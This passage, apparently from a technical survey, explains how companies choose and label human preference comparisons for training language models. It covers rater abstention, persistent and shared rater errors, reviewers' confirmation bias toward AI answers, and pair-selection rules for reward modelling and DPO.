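Part of this gain comes from how the rule is scored. Zhu and Nowak compare their rule with the best rule that must always answer. If the rater's true probability of rejection is within γ of one half, the rule that must answer is wrong at least ½ − γ of the time, so abstaining can't do worse. If the benchmark could abstain too, the learner would have to tell items just inside the margin from items just outside it, and the number of labels needed would again grow as 1/ε². The factor 1/γ² is also large, at 10,000 for γ = 0.01, a value they suggest.

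The company could have a person label the responses that its rule leaves unlabeled. If it flips a coin for each one instead, the error rate rises by at most γ times the share of responses within the margin. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) extends these results to neural networks.

### Raters who abstain

Raters can also decline to answer. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) compares two raters who become less sure as a response gets closer to the cut-off. When a response lies 1% of the range away from the cut-off, the first rater gives a considered answer 1% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the error rate is 49.5%. It takes on the order of 10,000 answers to detect which label this rater favors. The second rater replies "can't tell" 99% of the time and is otherwise always right, so about 100 queries bring a reliable answer. Halving the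 distance quadruples the number of queries needed for the first rater but only doubles it for the second.

The algorithm can use abstentions to locate the cut-off even when the labels are useless. It repeatedly queries the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the remaining range. If the rater abstains significantly less often at one of the outer points than in the middle, the cut-off must be nearer the middle than that outer point, so the algorithm drops the quarter of the range beyond it. It applies a similar test to the labels and acts on whichever test gives a clear result first. Unlike Castro and Nowak's search, it doesn't need to know the error rates in advance.

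This suggests that a company should offer its raters a "can't tell" button, but abstentions help in this way only if they become more common toward the cut-off. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the rater abstains 68% of the time throughout a stretch around the cut-off, so the abstentions don't help locate the cut-off within that stretch. Abstentions would be no more informative if raters pressed the button because a response was long or they were tired.

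With more features, the boundary is a curve or surface. Yan and colleagues lay a grid over all but one of the features and run a separate search at each grid point. If the boundary is only moderately smooth, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 with three features takes about 10 × 10 searches, and each additional feature multiplies that number by ten.

### Combining labels with comparisons

Xu and colleagues reduce the number of labels by using comparison queries, in which a labeler judges which of two items is more likely to be, say, unacceptable. The algorithm takes a batch of items and works as follows.

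1. Sort the batch with Quicksort, a standard sorting method, using the rater's comparisons.
2. Cut the sorted list into equal groups.
3. Run a binary search over the groups. At each step, ask the rater to label a few items from one group and take the majority.
4. Give every item above the final group one label and every item below it the other.

For a batch of 1,024 responses and a target error of 5%, the sort takes about 11,300 comparisons on average. Each group holds about 26 responses, so the binary search visits at most six groups. With nine labels per group, the company needs at most 54 labels. This number does not depend on how many features the rule has, because sorting turns the problem into a search for a cut-off. The method is worthwhile only if comparisons are much easier to get than labels. Xu and colleagues give the example of doctors, who may find it easier to say which of two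 patients is sicker than to assess either one precisely.

The guarantee holds only if the share of wrong comparisons is at most on the order of ε². Reversing about that share of pairs is enough to swap two stretches of the list on either side of the cut-off, each holding a share ε of the items. For a target ε of 5%, ε² is 0.25%. This limit is easier to meet than it looks, because a comparison counts as wrong only if it reverses an acceptable and an unacceptable item. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with a score that rises by one every 20 places, only about 0.06% of random pairs would count as wrong, which equals ε² for an ε of 2.5%.

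Carelessness is a bigger threat. If the rater also answers 10% of comparisons at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about 2% of random pairs count as wrong. Ignoring constants, the guarantee then covers only errors of about 14% or more. Random mistakes probably do less harm than the worst case assumed in the proof, but a company could not rely on the theorem.

### Ranking items with known positions

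Sometimes the company wants to rank responses by one rater's taste rather than learn a rule for accepting or rejecting them. Sorting 1,024 responses takes about 10,000 error-free comparisons if nothing is known about the responses. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) showed in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that far fewer are enough if each response has a known position in a space with few dimensions. Like Canal and colleagues, they assume that the rater prefers responses closer to an ideal point, so each comparison shows which side of a dividing plane that point is on.

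The dividing planes cut the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one ranking. With n items in d dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows only as n^(2d), compared with n! when the rankings are unrestricted. The table gives figures for 1,024 responses, which form 523,776 pairs.

| Dimensions | Bits needed to identify the ranking | Random pairs needed for an even chance of identifying it (at least) |
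|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 262,000 |
| 2 | 37 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 168 | 489,000 |
| 100 | about 1,370 | 520,000 |
| 1,023 or more | 8,769 | 523,000 |

The algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order. Before each comparison, it checks whether the earlier answers and the known positions already determine the result, and asks the rater only if they don't. The result is undetermined only if the comparison's plane crosses the cell that contains the ideal point. After j items, the probability of this is at most a constant times d/j². The next item has j possible comparisons, so it adds on the order of d/j queries, and the total over all n items is on the order of d log n.

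Random pairs do badly because at least d planes bound the final cell, and the sample must include all of them. However, much of this contrast comes from requiring the exact ranking, since the missing pairs are near-ties. By the noise-free bound for passive learning, on the order of d/ε random pairs, up to a logarithmic factor, should be enough to get all but a fraction ε of the pairs right.

The d log n figure is also an average over all possible rankings. Some arrangements of items need at least n − 1 queries in the worst case, even in two dimensions.

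If errors are independent, the company can repeat each open comparison and take the majority answer. With p = 0.1 and a 5% risk, Jamieson and Nowak's bound requires 41 answers per comparison. If a rater always repeats the same mistake, the algorithm instead compares both items with R other items and combines the results. It leaves out an item when it can't find enough others for this, and the theorem guarantees a correct ranking of at least n/(2R + 1) items. For 1,024 responses and the same p and risk, R has to be 91, so the guarantee covers only six responses.

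The positions substantially reduce the number of comparisons the rater must answer only when they have few dimensions. With 1,023 dimensions or more, all n! rankings of the company's responses are possible, so the positions don't reduce the number at all. Even at 100 dimensions, the bound on open comparisons applies only after the algorithm has placed 200 items. The company could compress the positions into two or three dimensions, but if this removes something the rater cares about, no ideal point will fit the rater's answers. The algorithm would then deduce some comparisons incorrectly, because it fills in most of the ranking without asking the rater.

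## Errors that asking again does not remove

Most of the methods so far deal with wrong answers by collecting more answers, which works when errors are independent. A *persistent error* recurs whenever the same rater answers the same query, so only other raters or other queries can correct it. Most raters make a *shared error* in the same direction, so asking other raters doesn't help either.

### Three explanations for a 60–40 vote

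Suppose the company shows two responses, A and B, to 1,000 raters, and 600 choose A. At least three situations could produce this vote.

- *Wavering.* Every rater leans slightly towards A and would choose it 60% of the time.
- *Fixed opposite views.* 600 raters always choose A because they like short answers, and 400 always choose B because they like thorough ones.
- *A shared mistake.* All the raters are trying to pick the more accurate response, which is B. Response A cites a court case that doesn't exist, and 600 raters never notice.

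If the raters waver, more votes will confirm that they slightly prefer A. If they hold fixed opposite views, nobody has made an error, and the company might give different users different responses. If they share a mistake, the company needs someone to check the citation. The company can't tell from the vote which situation it is in, because two raters picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, in all three.

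Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes reveal only the overall balance of preference, not its source. They also allow for raters who have no preference but have to choose because the form offers only two options. If such raters pick at random, they could make up as many as 80% of the voters in a 60–40 split in favor of A, with the other 20% all preferring A. A "can't tell" button would show how many there are.

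### Asking the same rater twice

Repeating the query to the same people separates wavering from fixed disagreement. Let qᵢ be the probability that rater i chooses A, and q the average of these probabilities over all raters. Two different raters disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A rater who answers twice gives two different answers with probability 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), which the company averages over raters. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives an identity:

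disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = 2 × the variance of qᵢ.

If all raters have the same probability of choosing A, the variance across raters is zero, and a rater asked twice disagrees with themselves as often as two raters disagree with each other. If each rater always repeats their own answer, all the disagreement is between raters.

| Situation behind the 60–40 vote | Different raters disagree | Same rater disagrees on a repeat |
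|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% choose at random | 48% | 40% |
| 60% always make the same mistake, 40% never do | 48% | 0% |

The extreme cases are easy to tell apart. If the company asks ten raters the same query again and all ten repeat their earlier answers, it can practically rule out wavering, because ten wavering raters would all do so only about once in 700 times. However, distinguishing a repeat disagreement rate of 48% from one of 40% would take about 300 repeats.

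The identity assumes that a rater's two answers are independent draws from the same probabilities. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will appear to have a fixed view, while one whose opinion has changed between answers will appear to waver. A delay between the two questions makes memory less of a problem but gives opinions more time to change.

The company also can't tell a fixed view from a fixed mistake by repeating a query, as the second and fourth rows of the table show. Saravanan and colleagues caution that the persistent part of disagreement may reflect different values or different readings of the instructions. To decide which it is, the company has to know whether the query has a right answer.

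In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) sort labelling tasks by why people disagree on the labels. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Classifying images follows rules that most people can apply, but some images are ambiguous. Identifying sexist language depends on people's own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement there is information worth keeping.

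They also retell a story about researchers who wrote detailed rules so that raters of television violence would agree closely. The raters did agree, but they shared an error, because the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

### How often people repeat their own answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed people pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where their first preference had been strong ("much better") and 17 of the 29 (59%) where it had been slight.

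If independent errors at a constant rate caused all the changes, the overall repeat rate of 68% would imply an error rate of 20%. The rate would be 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones, and the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more errors for slight preferences. However, participants could also answer "about the same", and the researchers counted a move to that option as a failure to repeat, so the true rate of reversals may be lower. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% margin of error around 68% would be about 11 percentage points even if the comparisons were independent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

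*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports more consistent raters on a different task. The raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact score is a stricter test than choosing the same side again. The average change was at most a third of a point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality, but 24 repeats are too few to conclude much.

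The identity holds only if the rate at which raters disagree with each other and the rate at which they fail to repeat their own choices come from the same queries and the same population of raters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them disagreed 29% of the time. Subtracting the 32% of choices that the chatbot users failed to repeat would give a negative variance, which is impossible.

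Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets where people score items from 0 to 100. In one, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of 281 cases, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

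In the other dataset, PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people who had no real opinion and 14 to people who had formed one on the spot. These counts do not show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classification also depends on their reading of the content.

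For a company that averages ratings, the most important finding by Ghafouri and colleagues is that raters' inconsistency was related to their verdicts. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Simple random noise would have widened the spread of scores without moving their average. Part of the link may be mechanical, because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better AI models.

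Experiments on numerical estimates show how much of a person's error persists. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess quantities such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then required a second, different guess. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) lists the average squared errors.

| When people made the second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Average if the errors were unrelated |
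|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 | 298 |
| Three weeks later (173 people) | 542 | 610 | 447 | 288 |

Averaging two guesses from the same person reduced the error of the first guess by only 8% when the second came immediately and by 18% when it came three weeks later. If the errors in the two guesses had been unrelated, averaging would have reduced the error by almost half. Steegen and colleagues confirmed in a larger, preregistered study that averaging helps both with and without the delay.

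Practice can remove even the small gain from averaging one person's repeated answers. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. Without training, averaging one person's estimates helped, and averaging different people's helped more. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people became much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time. Averaging one person's estimates then no longer helped, but averaging different people's still did. A company with experienced raters should therefore use its extra queries to ask more people.

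### Crowdworkers and experts

Asking different people may not remove an error if they all belong to the same kind of group. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a separate answer. To avoid having to settle disagreements within a group, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

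Wavering alone could produce the 9.2%, even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things. If the groups were identical, nobody declared a tie, and each rater independently erred 18% of the time, the groups would choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both were unanimous. Repeated judgments from the same raters would help distinguish wavering from a real difference between the groups, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely contain any.

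The choice of group did not change the ranking of the six chatbots in MultiPref, because most differences on single items cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots spread over the same range of win rates, switching groups would change at least one position in the ranking 86% of the time. When a company trains a model on the individual labels, the differences do not cancel out before training begins.

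Rates of agreement between people are also a poor guide to how well a model could do. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for a model that predicts their preferences. Suppose each pair has one right answer and every expert independently misses it 17% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always gave the right answer would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time. The paper's model reached 66%, so it may have much more room for improvement than the 71.4% limit suggests.

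AI models that act as raters also have persistent errors. Jha asked one model to judge 500 pairs of responses twice, with the same prompt and random seed, changing only the format of the answer. The two sets of verdicts matched on 47% of the pairs. Of the reversals, 146 went from A to B and 3 from B to A. Running the same format again would not have revealed this bias. Jha found another bias by swapping the order of the two responses, which made the three models tested reverse their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs.

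### Sorting when each pair has one fixed answer

A company with only one rater can work around persistent errors by asking different questions. Suppose it wants to rank its 1,024 responses, and the rater's answer for each pair is fixed and wrong with probability p. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, showed that a nearly correct ranking is possible if errors on different pairs are independent. Their method chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. With high probability, the total distance of the n items from their true positions then grows only in proportion to n, and the largest displacement in proportion to log n. On the order of n log n comparisons are enough, as in ordinary sorting.

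The method works because it compares each item with many others. If response 100 wrongly loses to response 900, its comparisons with hundreds of other responses still show roughly where it belongs.

Comparisons with other responses do not reveal which of two neighbours in the ranking is higher. Responses 500 and 501, for example, have the same true order relative to each of the other 1,022. The only evidence about their order is their direct comparison, which is wrong with probability p. At p = 0.1, even someone who knew the rest of the ranking would put the two in the wrong order 10% of the time.

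Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, extended this argument to items that are d places apart. They imagine exchanging the two items along with all their answers. A sorting algorithm can't notice the exchange, and it affects the probability of the answers only through the direct comparison and the comparisons with the d − 1 items in between. There are 2d − 1 of these, so any method gets the order wrong with probability at least

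½ × (p/(1 − p))^(2d − 1).

At p = 0.3, the formula gives a lower limit of 21% for neighbours, 3.9% for items two places apart and 0.7% for items three places apart. For neighbours, the direct argument gives a stricter limit of 30%. Nearby items therefore remain uncertain, but the uncertainty shrinks quickly with distance. Geissmann and colleagues used the formula to prove that no algorithm can improve on Braverman and Mossel's growth rates.

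They also made the computation feasible. By their calculation, the running time of Braverman and Mossel's algorithm grows as n to the power of about 270,000 at p = 0.1. Their algorithm takes time proportional to n log n if p is below ¼. It starts with a short list and roughly doubles it at each stage. A noisy search finds an approximate place for each new item, and a local re-sort then corrects the disorder caused by inserting so many at once.

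The guarantees concern very long lists. At p = 0.1, Braverman and Mossel's proof allows an average displacement of about 51 places per item. The constant in Geissmann and colleagues' proof is at least five million places, so it guarantees nothing for 1,024 responses. Real displacements are probably far smaller than either figure, but a company would have to run simulations to find out.

The same reasoning applies to a search for a cut-off. If the rater has a fixed wrong answer about response 512, the company can ask about 511 and 513 instead. It can tell a cut-off of 300 from one of 309 by taking the majority of the answers about the nine responses from 300 to 308, which is wrong 0.09% of the time at p = 0.1. It has only one answer for telling 300 from 301, and that answer is wrong 10% of the time, but the company will probably not mind an error of one position in the cut-off.

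The assumption that errors on different queries are independent is more doubtful. A rater who misunderstands the policy on medical advice will misjudge many medical responses in the same direction. If those responses sit close together on the list, the rater's judgments of neighbouring responses will repeat an error rather than correct it.

### When more votes make a wrong answer look certain

Adding raters usually makes a majority vote more accurate, but it makes the vote less accurate when most raters share the same error. Suppose 60% of all raters would wrongly choose the response with the invented court case. A single rater is then wrong 60% of the time, a majority of 11 raters 75% of the time, a majority of 25 raters 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters 98% of the time.

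The posterior misleads the company in the same way. If the company assumes independent errors at a rate of 0.4, a 60 to 40 split in 100 votes gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of the wrong response. The calculation is correct under its assumptions, but the votes mostly measure how many people miss an invented citation, so they are not separate pieces of evidence about which response is more accurate.

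Errors like this can go unnoticed when overall accuracy is good. Suppose 75% of raters are right on four fifths of the items and only 25% are right on the rest. A single rater is then right 65% of the time, and a majority vote among very many raters is right 80% of the time. Adding raters therefore raises overall accuracy while making the votes on the remaining fifth more reliably wrong. The vote margins don't reveal which items are wrong, because every item splits about 75 to 25.

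### People who check an AI's answers

People who oversee AI systems often see the same AI's answer before they judge it, so they share a source of error. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this situation with OpenAI models from 2023. Each question had two possible answers. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that most participants would know little about the subject.

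In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with the AI and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the AI's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting all of the AI's initial answers would have given 75%. On the questions the AI initially got wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants ended up with the right answer. In 20 of these 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

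So about 62% of participants failed on the questions that the AI had got wrong. If this rate applied to every such question, adding voters would make the majority almost certain to be wrong, as in the court case example. But some questions were probably easier than others, and a majority would have got those right.

The second study gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks and paid $17.50 per question. Participants gave a probability for each answer three times: at the start, after reading the AI's answer, and after about 20 minutes of online research. The researchers told them the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received the AI's suggestions for what to look up.

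The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. After 20 minutes of research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong, so asking them again on those questions produced more confident mistakes. Their confidence also rose in the second wave of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research still had some value, because participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

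A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73%. The average was nearly the same, but the standard deviation of individual scores was 12 percentage points in this group and 4 points among those who saw the AI's answers without suggestions. If each of 48 answers had the same 74% chance of being right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. A spread of only 4 points means that people tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong.

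That overlap matters more to a company than the average score. If nine raters with 73% accuracy made fully independent errors, their majority would be right 93% of the time. If every rater followed the AI, the majority would be right 75% of the time, whether there were nine raters or nine hundred. The ten unaided people's errors were surely not fully independent, since some questions were harder than others. Recchia and colleagues did not test how accurate their majority vote would have been.

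The researchers interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants may have found support for some of the AI's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion. Alternatively, web sources may have been misleading on some questions, which would also have raised confidence in the wrong answers. The unaided group could have helped rule this out, but it was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

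In the first study, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others on questions where the AI's initial answer was wrong, but the improvement in overall accuracy, from 69% to 73%, was not statistically significant.

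## Choosing which comparisons to label when training language models

A company that trains a chatbot on human preferences can generate as many responses to each prompt as it likes, but it can pay raters to compare only a few pairs of them. Sixteen responses to a single prompt form 120 pairs. Researchers have proposed many rules for selecting pairs, but their results conflict. Some report that they need only a sixth or a tenth of the usual labels, while others find that choosing pairs carefully is no better than picking them at random.

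### How labels train a model

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Liu, Shi and Sun (not the textbook of the same name) describes the two main ways of using preference labels.

The older way is to train a *reward model*, a network that gives every response a score. Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley–Terry model, applied to its scores, gives the raters' choices the highest possible probability. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model, computes 4,096 of them. The company then trains the chatbot, or *policy*, to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy.

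*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It uses

β × log(probability of the response under the new policy / its probability under the original policy)

as the response's score, where β is a constant, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to these scores. Each label pushes the policy towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one.

Reward modeling and DPO place different requirements on the pairs chosen for labeling. A reward model learns from the labeled pairs and then scores many unlabeled responses, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs.

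### Five rules and three pairs

Suppose the company has four responses to one prompt and wants to compare A with B, C or D. Its reward model is uncertain about the scores, so A's lead over each of the others has two equally likely values. B is about as good as A. C is an unusual response that may be better than A or much worse. D is certainly much worse than A.

| Opponent | A's lead | Predicted chance that the rater prefers A | Expected information (bits) | p(1 − p) × variance of the lead |
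|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.2 or 0.2 | 50% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| C | −1 or 3 | 61% | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| D | 3.5 or 4.5 | 98% | 0.003 | 0.004 |

- *Greatest uncertainty* picks B, because the predicted answer is closest to 50/50. The company already knows that the rater is nearly indifferent, so it learns almost nothing. A learner that follows this rule is noise-seeking.
- *Information gain* picks C. The two possible leads imply very different answers, so the answer helps to show which lead is correct.
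- *D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, also picks C. It aims to shrink the region of plausible feature weights as much as possible. One more comparison multiplies a standard measure of precision, the determinant of the information matrix, by 1 plus the figure in the last column. Here p is the chance that the rater prefers A if the lead has its average value.
- *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible set of scores at random and takes the response with the highest score. The "double" version draws again until a different response comes out on top. If one of the two is A, the other is C five times out of seven and B otherwise. It is never D, which loses to A in every draw.
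- *Large predicted quality gap* picks D, although its answer is the least informative of the three.

Bisection asks the question whose possible answers are closest to equally likely. This works well when every query has the same error rate, but not when choosing comparisons for people to label, where the error rate varies between comparisons.

### What the theory guarantees

D-optimal design tries to reduce uncertainty about the scores in general. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that a company should care about the narrower question of which response in each pair is better. If response A's lead is between 3 and 9, A is the better response even though the size of its lead is very uncertain. A lead between −0.1 and 0.2 is known almost exactly, but it could still favor either response.

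Their simpler algorithm therefore asks about the pair with the highest value of

half the width of the interval − |estimated lead|,

which is how far the interval has to shrink before it excludes zero. In the example, with the two possible leads as the ends of the interval, this is 0.2 for B, 1 for C and −3.5 for D, so the algorithm picks C.

Zhao and Jun illustrate the advantage with d pairs that each depend on a separate feature. The lead is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Always querying the pair with the most uncertain score takes on the order of d/ε² queries, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one. Their algorithm takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 queries compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

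They prove a more general guarantee for a second algorithm, which works in rounds and stops measuring pairs once the winner is clear. With probability at least 1 − δ, it identifies the better response in every pair. The leading term in the number of queries is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

ρ* = min over allocations of queries of [max over pairs of (variance of the estimated lead) / (true lead)²],

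where the variance is for one unit of querying effort. This is the difficulty of the hardest pair when the company divides its queries in the best possible way. The guarantee is *instance-dependent*, because it is smaller for easy sets of pairs. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can do much better. If no true lead exceeds 3, for example, ρ* is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in their lower bound.

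The theorem relies on strong assumptions about both the model and the rater.

1. The score is a weighted sum of known features.
2. The company knows how leads translate into probabilities, for example through the Bradley–Terry model.
3. No pair is an exact tie.
4. The company can repeat a query and get an independent answer each time.
5. The company knows a lower limit on p(1 − p) over all the pairs, which it needs for a warm-up stage.

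The warm-up also takes more than two million queries for ten features and 1,000 pairs, by the algorithm's formula, at a 5% risk of error. After its main stage, the algorithm repeats all of that stage's queries, because the confidence formula is valid only if the choice of queries doesn't depend on the answers. The same kind of dependence undermined Ben Or and Hassidim's proof for binary search. The simpler algorithm avoids both the warm-up and the repetition. Zhao and Jun report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets.

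Getting every pair right may not be the company's goal either. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 queries go to a pair in which the rater prefers the better response only 52.5% of the time, even though picking the wrong winner in that pair would hardly matter to users.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead judge queries by how much they help improve the policy. They show that an existing algorithm can waste its queries. The algorithm favors responses whose advantage over a baseline response is uncertain, then compares two responses from the resulting policy. In their example, the baseline is the best of three responses, but the policy keeps producing the other two. The algorithm therefore compares those two with each other, and its uncertainty about the baseline never shrinks. If the range of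 possible rewards is ten times the weight of the penalty for drifting, the policy has at least a 16% chance of remaining far from optimal for about 11,000 rounds.

If new responses are always compared with the original policy's, and the original usually writes poor ones, the new response wins nearly every time and the company never learns which of its good responses is best. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard of comparison rises during training. For a simplified problem with a fixed set of responses, they prove that the loss from imperfect policies no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

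*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also compares successive policies. Its algorithm draws plausible feature weights at random, as in Thompson sampling, and trains a policy that is nearly optimal for those weights. A second version collects a batch of possible comparisons and uses optimal design to choose which ones to show raters, so several people can answer at once. For the basic version, the average loss per round falls roughly as 1/√T after T rounds. The proof assumes a linear score, the Bradley–Terry model and a training method that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy.

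### The tenfold and thousandfold savings

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model in four ways.

1. *Offline*: collect all the labels on responses from the original model, then train a reward model, then the policy.
2. *Periodic*: repeat this after every 25,600 choices, with new responses from the latest policy.
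3. *Online*: update the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, and the query is a random pair of them.
4. *Information-directed*: do the same, but query the pair for which an ensemble of 100 reward models disagrees most about the probability of the answer.

The fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000.

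These choices were all simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback, scored both responses, and a program chose between them at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The simulated rater therefore had fixed preferences and independent errors, and followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to measure how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. They argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger and more complex than the trained model.

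The tenfold saving also combines the effects of selection and online training, so it doesn't estimate what a company would save by choosing its pairs better. Online training changes which responses the raters see, since the policy improves while the labels come in. It also needed a small constant added to each training signal, without which performance collapsed partway through. The effect of selection is the difference between the third and fourth methods. Asghari and colleagues plot this as a gap between two curves and describe it as large, but don't state how many choices it saves.

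The thousandfold figure is a projection from curves that Asghari and colleagues fitted to each method's results. The extended curves suggest that a million choices with the new method would be as useful as a billion offline ones. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends their curve by a factor of 5,000. Together, the two figures imply that the number of offline choices needed grows as roughly the 2.2nd power of the number the new method needs. If the true power were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold.

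In one of their examples, a prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing pairs at random will sometimes waste a rater's time on two responses that say the same thing.

### Pairs with a large difference in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested selection rules on a much more varied set of responses. Thirty language models from 12 families answered each prompt, and each rule picked two of the answers. A large language model then judged the pair, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won.

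They proposed two rules for choosing pairs of responses with large gaps in quality. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* pairs the best response in one random draw of the scores with the worst in another. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest plausible gap given the uncertainty. For each rule, they used the resulting pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale of 0 to 100.

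| How the pairs were chosen | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference probability (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for their large gaps gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's advantage over random pairs came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, which reduced the labeling by only a third.

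Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection. It was good at finding the best responses, so it often compared two strong ones, and the differences between them were too small to teach the model much.

The method in the last row of the table always pairs an answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and treats the larger model's answer as better. It uses no human labels, yet it gave the best DPO result. Much of the benefit of a large gap therefore seems to come from the contrast between the two responses and not from the rater's judgment. However, the method produced poor reward models, and its results fell sharply when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar training methods.

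A company copying the whole procedure would also have to generate 30 answers per prompt, so the procedure saves labels rather than computation.

### When random pairs do as well

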